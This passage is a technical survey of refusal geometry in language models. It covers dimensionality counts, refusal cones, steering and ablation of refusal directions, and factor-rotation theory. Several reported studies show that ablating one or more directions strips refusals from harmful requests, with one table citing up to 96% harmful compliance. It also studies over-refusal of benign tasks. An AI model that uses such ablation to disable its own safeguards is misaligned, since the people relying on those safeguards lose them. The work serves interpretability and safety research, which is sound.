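*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* applied the 80% rule to Llama 3.1 8B without a null of this kind. The prompts placed harmless, sensitive-sounding or harmful text inside five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decryption and answering questions from a supplied passage. In one prompt, the model had to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Refusing counts as over-refusal because classifying the sentence doesn't help anyone kill. The model produced 48 over-refusals and 25 refusals of harmful requests.

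At layer 11, explaining 80% of the variance took 11 components for over-refusals and 8 for refusals of harmful requests. The largest component explained 23% of the variance for over-refusals and 31% for harmful-request refusals. The paper concludes that over-refusal is "genuinely distributed across more independent directions, not merely noisier".

The variety of tasks can't explain the gap, because it should have had the opposite effect. The over-refusals came from only two tasks (20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation), while the refusals of harmful requests came from all five. The sentences inside the tasks might explain it, because they came from different collections for the two groups, and the over-refused ones may have covered more topics.

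The unequal numbers of prompts are a more serious problem. Twenty-five activations can vary along at most 24 dimensions, and 48 along at most 47. Suppose both groups came from the same population, in which three components hold 70% of the variance and the other 30% is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions. In a sample, that 30% is spread over all the available components, including the first three, so each gets about 1.25 percentage points with 25 prompts and 0.64 with 48. Reaching 80% would then take about 8 components in total with 25 prompts and 16 with 48. This gap is larger than the one in the paper, even though the two kinds of refusal are assumed to be the same. A fairer comparison would draw 25 of the 48 over-refusals at random, count their components, and repeat many times.

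The paper also has a larger and better balanced data set, with 12 tasks, 233 over-refusals and 270 refusals of harmful requests. For this data, it reports how much of each set of refusal directions the single best direction captures. In Llama, the share was 47% for over-refusal and 80% for harmful requests. The shares were 75% and 79% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% and 74% in Gemma 3 4B. Over-refusal was more varied in all three models, but the difference was large only in Llama.

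Even a perfect count of this kind would measure only how refused prompts differ from one another. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, so a direction that is equally strong in every refusal adds nothing to the count. For example, the two harmful prompts had activations (5, 4, 2) and (3, 6, 0), and their difference-in-means direction from the harmless prompts was r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the variance between the two harmful prompts lies along (2, −2, 2), which is almost perpendicular to r (cosine −0.12).

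### The token where the reply begins

Chat models read a few fixed marker tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Many researchers look for refusal at one of these markers, because the model has read the whole request by then and hasn't yet begun to answer. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured participation ratios there in four models, using 128 texts for GPT-OSS and 240 for each of the others.

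| Model | At the marker token | At the marker token, coordinates rescaled | In the request (last token / average of tokens) | Share of the shuffled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 / 40.4 | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 / 32.7 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 97.3 / 26.7 | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | not reported | 8.4% |

The paper's headline figure for GPT-OSS is 12.8, but that is the rescaled value. The one comparable with 14.7, 8.6 and 10.2 is 9.4.

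The last column compares each ratio with the one Reblitz-Richardson got after shuffling every coordinate separately. This is close to a permutation null, but it tests the overall spread rather than individual components. The percentages also depend on the number of texts. For the three models with 240 texts, the shuffled ratios work out to between about 205 and 225, close to the maximum of 239. With more texts, the shuffled ratio would rise while an unshuffled ratio of about 10 would barely change, so the percentage would shrink. The comparison therefore shows that the coordinates at this token are strongly correlated, but the exact percentages mean little.

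Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the refusal decision lies in a narrow channel of 8 to 15 effective dimensions. The ratios are much lower at the marker than in the text of the request, but part of the difference may arise because the marker is the same token in every prompt. Its activation varies only through what the model carries over from earlier tokens, whereas the last token of the request often differs between prompts. The ratio also covers everything that varies at the marker, including topic. In OLMo 3, the refusal direction has less variance than at least 90% of random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance, so it probably contributes little to the 14.7.

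A narrow space also undermines a common test of whether two things are related. For example, if a researcher projects the refusal direction onto a subspace of moral directions, how low a value suggests that refusal doesn't involve morality depends on the number of dimensions in the whole space. A random direction in d equally important dimensions has a typical projection of √(k/d) onto a k-dimensional subspace. For a three-dimensional subspace, that is 0.03 when d is 4,096 and 0.45 when d is 14.7.

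Reblitz-Richardson checked the test on a case with a known answer. For OLMo 3, projecting each of three moral directions, taken from different data sets, onto the subspace of the other two at the marker token gave values of 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations was higher, at 0.557. Since the test didn't distinguish moral directions from random ones, a low value for refusal at this token would prove very little. GPT-OSS was the exception, with a moral value of 0.53 against a 95th percentile of 0.48 for random directions.

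Angles between directions also need careful interpretation. At the marker token in OLMo 3, the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment had a cosine of 0.10, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random directions. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation. But if the random cosines are roughly normal, more than a third of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular.

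### Variance and influence

All of these counts assume that directions with more variance matter more. *Representation biases* (2025) gives a counterexample, a network trained to classify its inputs by two yes/no features, one easy to compute and one hard. Both features had the same role in the output, but in the network's last internal layer the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. An analyst who kept just the largest components could therefore discard a feature the network needed.

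Reblitz-Richardson found a similar mismatch in OLMo 3, using the principal components of the differences between activations on morally loaded texts and on matched neutral ones. The component with the most variance was also the most closely aligned with harm. But copying only this component between paired requests had 3% of the effect on refusal that copying everything had, and 5% of the effect on moral judgment.

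Variance can be more informative when it is measured on the change that safety training causes in a model's activations, because this leaves out much of the variation that was there already. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) computed the principal components of this change and found that it was approximately low-rank at every layer. Several perpendicular components predicted whether the model would refuse, but components taken directly from the safety-trained model's activations did not.

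Another way to choose the number of components is to test how many work best on a separate task. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) ranked components by their variance on ordinary prompts and used them to detect harmful ones. In all six models tested, detection was best with the top 10 components and got worse as more were added, so high-variance components can carry information about harm. The paper describes this result as consistent with the nearly one-dimensional refusal that Arditi and colleagues reported. But it measured detection of harmful prompts, while Arditi and colleagues measured control over refusal.

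## How many directions are needed to control refusal?

The number of directions that control refusal depends on how researchers count them. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for perpendicular directions that each control refusal alone and found up to five. Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest subspace that controls refusal and found that one dimension is enough. Both results can be true of the same model, because several directions can have the same effect.

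### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues don't compute their directions from average activations. They use gradient descent to search for a direction with two properties. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must suppress refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They then search for several perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N at once, and require every combination with non-negative weights to have both properties. The result is a refusal cone:

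$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. It excludes negative weights because subtracting one refusal direction would counteract the other.

The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it, ablated each one, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. The worst directions became weaker as the number of dimensions rose, and directions at the edges of the cone tended to fail before those between them. The decline was faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the worst directions became much weaker at five dimensions. Inducing refusal was easier,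 and almost every direction in the Qwen cones did so, even in cones with many dimensions. The number of dimensions a cone can have therefore depends on which intervention researchers test and how weak they allow its worst direction to be.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions complement each other. For each prompt, they sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This suppressed more refusals than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction, although the advantage disappeared when they took many samples. The benefit grew with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that this model doesn't support a larger cone.

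Because later layers can mix perpendicular directions, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer l:

$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu\right)$$

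They added this condition to the search and found several directions that roughly meet it and suppress refusal better than random ones. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. That could mean that a model has only a few such directions, or that each extra condition makes the search harder. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

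The paper concludes that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. But it notes as a limitation that the search trained every direction to produce the same target responses, which came from interventions along the difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have found many ways to reproduce the effect of that one direction.

### One dimension for safety refusals, more for instructed ones

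Wang and colleagues give each subspace two scores. One is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses after steering, and the other is the share of expected refusals that disappear after ablation. In both cases, the response must also be coherent. If S(k) is either score for a k-dimensional subspace, the behaviour has steering dimensionality t when

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

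For t = 1 there is no smaller subspace to compare, so only the second condition can be tested.

The experiments tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction did almost as well as any larger subspace. In Qwen, however, ablating three or five dimensions made the responses less coherent, which lowered the score, so only one and two dimensions could be compared.

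They built the subspaces in three ways from the differences between 200 pairs of activations. K-Means groups the differences into clusters and uses each cluster's average, so with one cluster it gives the difference-in-means direction. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the mean difference, so it can miss a direction that all the pairs share.

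For example, the three-coordinate prompts from the start give the differences (5, 4, 2) − (2, 1, 0) = (3, 3, 2) and (3, 6, 0) − (0, 1, 2) = (3, 5, −2). Their mean is (3, 4, 0), which is the difference in means. PCA subtracts this mean, which leaves (0, −1, 2) and (0, 1, −2), so the first principal component lies along (0, −1, 2). Ignoring sign, its cosine with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.36. SVD does not subtract the mean, and its first direction has a cosine of 0.997 with r. This may explain why only K-Means and SVD controlled refusal effectively in Llama, although all three methods worked in Qwen.

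Wang and colleagues also studied instructed refusals, where the prompt tells the model to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Five dimensions were not enough to control these refusals. In Llama, the K-Means scores mostly stopped improving after three dimensions, but ablation still didn't suppress the refusals. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made many responses incoherent.

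This doesn't necessarily mean that instructed refusal has more dimensions, because Wang and colleagues built the two sets of pairs differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts before the model answered. For instructed refusals, they compared activations at the end of a refusing answer and a helpful answer to the same question. Those activations may reflect the wording of a finished refusal more than the state that led to it. Comparing the same harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse would match the safety comparison more closely.

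They also found that ablating the safety-refusal subspace had little effect on instructed refusals, so the two kinds of refusal don't appear to rely on the same direction. This result doesn't depend on the answer-based pairs.

### How one readout produces a cone

A toy model, not taken from these papers, shows how a behaviour can be one-dimensional and still have a refusal cone. Its activations have two coordinates, a and b. Harmful prompts have a = b = 1, harmless prompts have a = b = 0, and the model refuses when a + b is greater than 1.5. The decision depends only on this sum, so the model has a single linear readout.

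Now ablate the direction at an angle θ from the a axis, u = (cos θ, sin θ). The projection of a harmful activation on u is cos θ + sin θ, and removing that component lowers a + b by (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 + sin 2θ. The sum that remains is

$$2 - (1 + \sin 2\theta) = 1 - \sin 2\theta$$

Between 0° and 90°, this is never more than 1, so ablating any direction in the quadrant stops the refusal. Adding 1.6 units of any of these directions to a harmless activation raises the sum to at least 1.6, so the model refuses. The whole quadrant is a two-dimensional refusal cone, although the model has only one mechanism.

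With N equal inputs instead of two, a harmful prompt has a sum of N. Suppose the threshold is a fraction t of that sum. Ablating one input leaves N − 1, which is below the threshold tN as long as

$$N < \frac{1}{1-t}$$

Ablating an edge of the cone removes 1/N of the sum, which is half with two inputs, a third with three and a fifth with five. Ablating any other non-negative combination of the inputs removes at least as much, so the whole cone works if its edges do. The edges get weaker as the dimension rises and fail before the other directions, as they did in real models. Ablating an edge leaves 75% of the sum with four inputs and 80% with five, so a threshold between those values would allow a four-dimensional cone, like the one in Gemma 2 2B, but not a five-dimensional one.

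The size of the cone doesn't even determine the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a threshold of 75%, ablating one input leaves 90% of the sum, so the model still refuses. Ablating an equal combination of five inputs leaves only 50%, so the model stops refusing. Two such combinations with no inputs in common are perpendicular directions and form a cone. The largest possible cone depends on the threshold, not on the number of inputs.

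The toy model also reproduces the apparent complementarity. If a harmful prompt has the activation (4, 0), ablating the direction at 22.5° stops the refusal, but ablating the one at 67.5° leaves a sum of 2, so the model still refuses. For (0, 4), the results are reversed. Choosing the best direction for each prompt therefore helps, even though the readout is the same for every prompt.

Representational independence also doesn't show that there are separate mechanisms. Suppose the activation also contains unrelated information, perpendicular to a and b, with a length of 10. Ablating a then changes the cosine between the activation and the b axis only from 0.0990 to 0.0995. The two directions are almost perfectly independent, but they contribute to the same sum. Ablating both also suppresses more refusals than ablating one. For a strongly harmful prompt with a = b = 1.6, ablating a leaves a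 sum of 1.6, while ablating both leaves 0.

In the toy model, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b changes nothing, so many different vectors have the same effect on refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the same argument about real networks in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a change to the activations has no effect on the output, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change what the vector does. They tested this on five traits, such as formality and politeness, by adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors. The average effect on the traits was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, which they consider negligible. But refusal was not one of the traits, and the random vectors always had length 1, so some may have been small compared with the steering vector.

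All of this shows that a cone doesn't require several mechanisms, but real models may still have more than one. A real network has many nonlinear layers between the activation and the refusal, and these may contain several readouts or no linear ones. The toy model also has no later layers in which perpendicular directions could affect each other, though that effect is compatible with a single readout too. For example, if a and b both started at 1 and a later layer added (a + b)/2 to each, b would normally rise to 2, but it would rise only to 1.5 if a were ablated first.

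### Counting the directions of gradients

Gradients can distinguish some cases that cones can't. The gradient of a refusal score is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the score fastest. If the score depends on a single linear readout w, so that f(x) = g(w·x) for some smooth function g, then

$$\nabla f(x) = g'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

The gradient's length varies from prompt to prompt, but the gradient always lies along w. In a smooth version of the toy model, every gradient points along (1, 1), no matter how many dimensions the refusal cone has.

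The average gradient outer product combines the gradients at n activations into one matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The rank of M is the number of independent directions in which the score changes. For a single linear readout, it is one. If the model instead has two separate detectors and refuses when either a or b is greater than 0.75, the gradient points along (1, 0) near the threshold for a and along (0, 1) near the threshold for b. Prompts that include both cases give a matrix of rank two. As with factors, the prompts must vary a and b separately, because if the two were equal in every prompt, both detectors would respond equally and the rank would be one.

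*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains when this count works. If a function depends on its input only through r projections, its gradients span exactly those r directions, except in degenerate cases. The paper also proves that, for inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, a fitted predictor's gradients can reveal the subspace they span before its predictions are accurate.

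*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the recursive feature machine, which uses the matrix M to find important directions. It fits a predictor, computes M, fits a new predictor that gives more weight to the directions with large eigenvalues, and repeats. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the method to language models and describes it as especially useful when more than one direction matters.

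In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) used this method to look for several refusal directions in Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, steering along the top direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second direction induced some refusals but soon made the output nonsensical. The third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth had none at all. If a refusal direction must both induce and suppress refusal, only the top direction clearly qualifies.

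However, the gradients in this experiment come from a classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, not from the language model's refusal score. Some of the later directions may therefore help recognise harm without helping cause refusal. Winninger leaves open whether the failure to induce refusal comes from the model's structure or an implementation mistake.

### When one direction is not enough

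The later directions did matter for ablation. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each model gave harmful information after Winninger ablated up to five directions, with less weight on the later ones.

| Model | No ablation | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
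| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Ablating random directions had no such effect, except in the 1.7B model. Winninger concludes that one direction is enough in small models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Other ways of finding a single direction didn't do much better in Qwen3 8B, with results between 2% and 23%.

This is better evidence against a single linear readout than a cone is. Ablating a single readout w would remove its whole signal. With two separate detectors, ablating one coordinate of (1, 1) leaves the other at 1, and the model still refuses. Only directions between about 12° and 78° in the plane of a and b then stop the refusal when ablated, which is a narrower range than one mechanism would produce.

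Even five directions did little in the 14B model, so the experiment doesn't establish how many it would need. Size alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Arditi and colleagues found effective single directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Reasoning may be part of the explanation. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that steering a reasoning model along one direction reversed 39% of refusals when its original chain of thought was kept, but 94% when the model rewrote it.

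A method can also need many directions because it doesn't put the ones that control refusal first. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) ablated increasing numbers of principal directions. One was enough in Gemma. In Qwen, the refusal rate was still 92% after one direction, and fell to 24% after five and 1% after 20. In Llama, it started at 97% and was 85% after one direction, 80% after three, 92% after five and 10% after 20.

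These numbers are upper bounds on the number of directions needed. If the controlling direction were an equal mixture of 20 principal directions, removing them one at a time would take away a twentieth of the signal at each step, but removing the mixture itself would take away all of it. A single readout could also produce a rise like the one in Llama between three and five directions, if one of the removed components had been lowering the refusal score.

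The number may also depend on how developers word the refusals they train on. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo 2 1B. During training, the gradient of the loss on the first token of a refusal, with respect to the last layer's activation h, is

$$\nabla_h \ell = Wp - w_r$$

Here w_r is the output vector of the token that the model should produce, and Wp is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If every training refusal starts with "I", w_r is the same for all of them, so training tends to push the activations in one shared direction. The directions vary more if the refusals start in different ways.

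Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest square. For the list of first tokens, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four first tokens. For the activations of harmful prompts, measured relative to the mean for harmless prompts, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3.

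To test the effect of wording, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in each copy's refusals from 1 to 16. At similar refusal rates, copies with more varied first tokens had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction suppressed fewer of their refusals. The experiment used one small model and didn't test whether ablating several directions would suppress the remaining refusals. Still, it suggests that the number of refusal directions depends partly on the training data, and so could differ between models that refuse the same requests.

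### Several mechanisms or several inputs to one

If a model still refuses after ablation, researchers first need to check that they removed the signal they targeted. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained classifiers to predict a quantity from a model's activations, ablated the directions those classifiers used, and then trained new ones. The new classifiers recovered the original accuracy in every case. Refusal that persists after ablation could therefore come from a second mechanism or from what remains of the same signal. Ablating the difference in means prevents this recovery for linear classifiers of the same two classes in the same layer, but ablating other directions is not guaranteed to do so.

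A more direct test would measure how much of each of two directions is needed to induce refusal, then add both at once, each at two thirds of the amount it needed alone. In the toy model with one readout, each direction alone needs slightly more than 1.5 units, so the combination adds about 1 to each coordinate. The sum is about 2, so the model refuses. With separate detectors, each direction needs slightly more than 0.75, so the combination adds only about 0.5 to each coordinate and the model answers. In a real network, the directions could interact in the layers between the intervention and the point where the network determines whether to refuse, so the test would be most convincing when the intervention is close to that point.

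Even if a researcher computes gradients from the model's own refusal score instead of a classifier, a single late readout can also have gradients in many directions in earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers in between transform each prompt differently. Labunets found that the stable rank of the first-token gradients was about twice as high in a middle layer of OLMo 2 as near the end. If the number of directions fell to one in late layers, that would suggest that several inputs converge on one decision.

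Some results suggest that different kinds of refusal converge on a shared decision. Joad and colleagues found that steering along directions for different kinds of refusal had nearly the same effect, but their ablations left several components of refusal in place. Separate inputs to a shared decision would produce this pattern, because strengthening any input can trigger the decision, while removing one leaves the others. However, separate detectors would produce the same pattern. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to safety, using matched prompts and a training procedure designed to isolate refusal from differences in content. It describes both as a shared commitment to refuse that the model later specifies by type.

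## Why do the data not determine the axes of a subspace?

Suppose a researcher has decided that refusal has two dimensions and wants to name them. Each name must refer to a particular axis, perhaps one for harm and one for style. A factor model can't determine these axes, because infinitely many pairs of axes fit the same data equally well.

### Two lines of algebra

When the factors are uncorrelated, the loadings Λ affect the predicted covariance only through the product ΛΛᵀ. Let T be any rotation, or more generally any orthogonal matrix, which means that TTᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

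$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)^{\top} = \Lambda T T^{\top} \Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

so the loadings ΛT predict exactly the same covariance as Λ. Correlated factors leave even more freedom. If Φ is their correlation matrix and A is any invertible matrix, then

$$(\Lambda A)\left(A^{-1}\Phi A^{-\top}\right)(\Lambda A)^{\top} = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top}$$

The only restriction on A is that the new factors must still have variance 1. Two correlated axes can turn separately, so describing every alternative takes two angles, whereas two perpendicular axes have to turn together and need only one.

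Take the six tests again, but with uncorrelated verbal and numerical factors. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives these loadings:

| | Verbal factor | Numerical factor | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.7 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Each numerical test | 0 | 0.7 | 0.495 | −0.495 |

With the new axes, two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.495² + 0.495² = 0.49, and two tests of different abilities correlate at 0.495² − 0.495² = 0. The old axes give the same values. Both sets of axes therefore fit the data equally well by every measure, and testing more people wouldn't help choose between them.

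The verbal tests could instead be three measurements of how harmful a request is, and the numerical tests three measurements of how a refusal is worded. The factors "harm" and "style" would then fit the data exactly as well as "general refusal" and "harm versus style". The first pair suggests two separate states inside the model, while the second suggests one state that raises all six measurements and another that raises one set of three while lowering the other.

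### What survives a rotation

Claims about the whole subspace don't depend on its axes. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit axes, ablating the subspace changes an activation x to

$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

and QQᵀ is the same for Q and QT. The angles between this subspace and another one also stay the same, as do the communalities and the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier that uses all the axes.

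The choice of axes does affect claims about a single axis, such as how much variance it explains, how close it is to another direction, and what steering along it does. For example, the harmful and harmless means from the three-coordinate example differ by (3, 4, 0). The projections of this difference on r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and s = (0, 0, 1) are 5 and 0, so the second axis appears unrelated to harm. On (r + s)/√2 and (r − s)/√2, which span the same plane, both projections are about 3.5.

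A significant result for a subspace also doesn't show that any single axis is significant. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) tests whether a whole subspace predicts an outcome, then rotates the axes to make them easier to interpret. It doesn't test the rotated axes individually.

### Simple structure, varimax and oblique rotation

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the axes that give the simplest pattern of loadings, which he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes his five rules from 1947. Each test should have a loading of zero on at least one factor, and each factor should have a set of tests that don't load on it. For any two factors, several tests should load on one but not the other, only a few should load on both, and, when there are four or more factors, many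 should load on neither.

Thurstone rotated the factors by hand and checked a plot of each pair of factors. In a convincing solution, the points formed two streaks from the origin, one along each axis. When the points filled a circle evenly, Thurstone wrote, the plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion, from 1958, turned this into a calculation. It chooses the rotation that maximises

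$$V = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} a_{i\ell}^{4} - \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} a_{i\ell}^{2}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where a_{iℓ} is the rotated loading of test i on factor ℓ, p is the number of tests and k is the number of factors. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is large when some loadings are large and the others are near zero. In the example, V is 0.12 for the verbal and numerical factors and falls to zero for the general and contrast factors, where all squared loadings are equal.

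Varimax therefore picks the verbal and numerical factors. But it would pick them even if a general factor and a contrast factor had produced the scores, because the correlations would be the same. Varimax favors simple loadings by design, and the data can't confirm that this choice is right unless the factors meet some further condition.

Varimax also keeps the axes perpendicular, so they can't line up with factors that correlate. If the verbal and numerical factors correlate at 0.8, varimax can at best give every test a loading of 0.63 on one factor and 0.31 on the other. Oblique rotation lets the axes meet at other angles. One oblique criterion, quartimin, multiplies each test's squared loadings on the two factors, adds up the products, and minimizes the total. Here the total can reach zero, with each test loading 0.7 on its own factor and 0 on the other, and the factors correlating at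 0.8.

For refusal, oblique axes make more sense as a starting point, since harmfulness and refusal correlate strongly in ordinary prompts and perpendicular axes would mix the two. However, the correlation between the factors then depends on which axes the analyst chooses, so the analyst can't cite it as an independent finding about the model.

### Assumptions that fix the axes

Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax can do more than simplify the loadings. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that independent variables whose joint distribution looks the same from every angle must be Gaussian (normally distributed). Independent factors with any other distribution therefore leave a visible orientation in the data.

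Varimax relies on the factors having a higher kurtosis than a Gaussian variable. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one that is usually near its mean but occasionally far away. Rohe and Zeng assume that the rows of the data are independent draws from one distribution, that the factors are independent of each other, and that each has a kurtosis above 3. They prove that, with unlimited data, applying varimax to the scores instead of the loadings recovers the factors, up to their order and signs. They also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. Factors this sparse therefore meet the kurtosis assumption, which gives Thurstone's preference for zeros a statistical justification.

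Their main example is a table of the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the first eight principal components showed streaks at odd angles, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes. The amount of data varimax needs depends on the number of factors and how far their kurtosis is above 3. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) works out conditions under which the method succeeds or fails.

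A typical set of refusal prompts can break these assumptions. When half the prompts are harmful, a yes/no harm factor has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Suppose a researcher tries to separate harmfulness from refusal by collecting equal numbers of prompts for all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered, and scores each factor as +1 or −1. The average fourth power of the scores on each correct axis is then 1. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, half the scores on each become 0 and the other half become ±√2, so the average rises to 2. Varimax chooses the axes with the higher average, which are the wrong ones. Its first factor would separate harmful prompts that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered, and its second would separate harmful prompts that it answered from harmless ones that it refused.

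The correct axes can still be recovered in this case, because the two factors are independent and not Gaussian. The analyst would have to minimise the criterion instead of maximising it. Alternatively, if only one prompt in ten were harmful, the harm factor's kurtosis would be 8.1, well above 3. But harmfulness and refusal correlate in ordinary prompts, which violates the independence assumption whatever the proportion of harmful prompts.

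Loadings are sparse if each measurement depends on only a few factors. That is plausible for a test of arithmetic, but there is little reason to expect it of a coordinate in the residual stream, since rotating the whole stream would spread every factor over all the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. It seems safer to assume that the factors are sparse, meaning that each is active in only a few prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation with a few items from a large learned dictionary, rely on this assumption.

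We could also assume that no loading is negative. This rules out the contrast factor, which has loadings of −0.495. It also rules out every rotation of the uncorrelated verbal and numerical factors except swapping them, because each factor has tests that depend on it alone. Without such tests, the assumption is too weak to fix the axes. For the factors that correlate at 0.8, the perpendicular varimax axes could turn by up to 27 degrees in either direction before any loading became negative.

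Data from several conditions can also fix the axes. Suppose the loadings stay the same in two groups of people, but the verbal factor has twice as much variance in the second group. The verbal and numerical factors are uncorrelated in both groups. The general and contrast factors are uncorrelated in the first group but correlate at 0.33 in the second, so requiring zero correlation in both groups rules them out. This method works only if the true factors are uncorrelated in every condition and their variances change by different proportions. A researcher could try it on refusal with one set of prompts that vary more in harmfulness and another that vary more in the style of refusal they provoke. The assumption most likely to fail is that the loadings stay constant, because a change of topic might alter how the model represents harmfulness and refusal style.

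*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives more general results of this kind. It defines concepts geometrically and gives conditions under which data can identify them.

### Scores that the model leaves open

Even after an analyst fixes the axes, a factor model doesn't determine each person's values on the factors. This problem is separate from rotation, and Waller (2023) notes in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that few textbooks mention it.

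It arises because the tests predict a factor only partly. Let f̂ be the best linear prediction of a factor f from the tests, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that it explains. Then

$$f = \hat{f} + e$$

where e has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with every test. Now reverse the sign of e, which gives f′ = f̂ − e. The new scores have the same variance as the old ones and the same correlation with every test, so they fit the model equally well. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

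$$\rho^2 - (1 - \rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that the correlation between two equally valid sets of factor scores can be as low as 2ρ² − 1. Three tests with loadings of 0.58 give a ρ² of 0.6, so the correlation can be as low as 0.2. In that case, one set might rank a person near the top and the other near the bottom. The verbal factor's three loadings of 0.7 give a ρ² of 0.74 and a minimum correlation of 0.48. Ten such tests would raise the minimum to 0.81.

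Analysts avoid this problem by working with predictions of the factors, which Beauducel (2015) describes as linear combinations of the observed variables. A principal component score or a projection on a refusal direction is already such a combination, so in effect ρ² is 1 and only one set of scores is possible once the researcher has chosen the axis.

The problem returns when someone fits a factor model to activations, as Shafran and colleagues did. Their coordinates within each region are predictions of the factors, averaged over the values the factors could have. But an activation has so many coordinates that little uncertainty may remain. If 4,096 coordinates each had a loading of only 0.1 and independent noise, ρ² would be 0.98 and the minimum correlation 0.95.

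### Why the axes usually come out perpendicular

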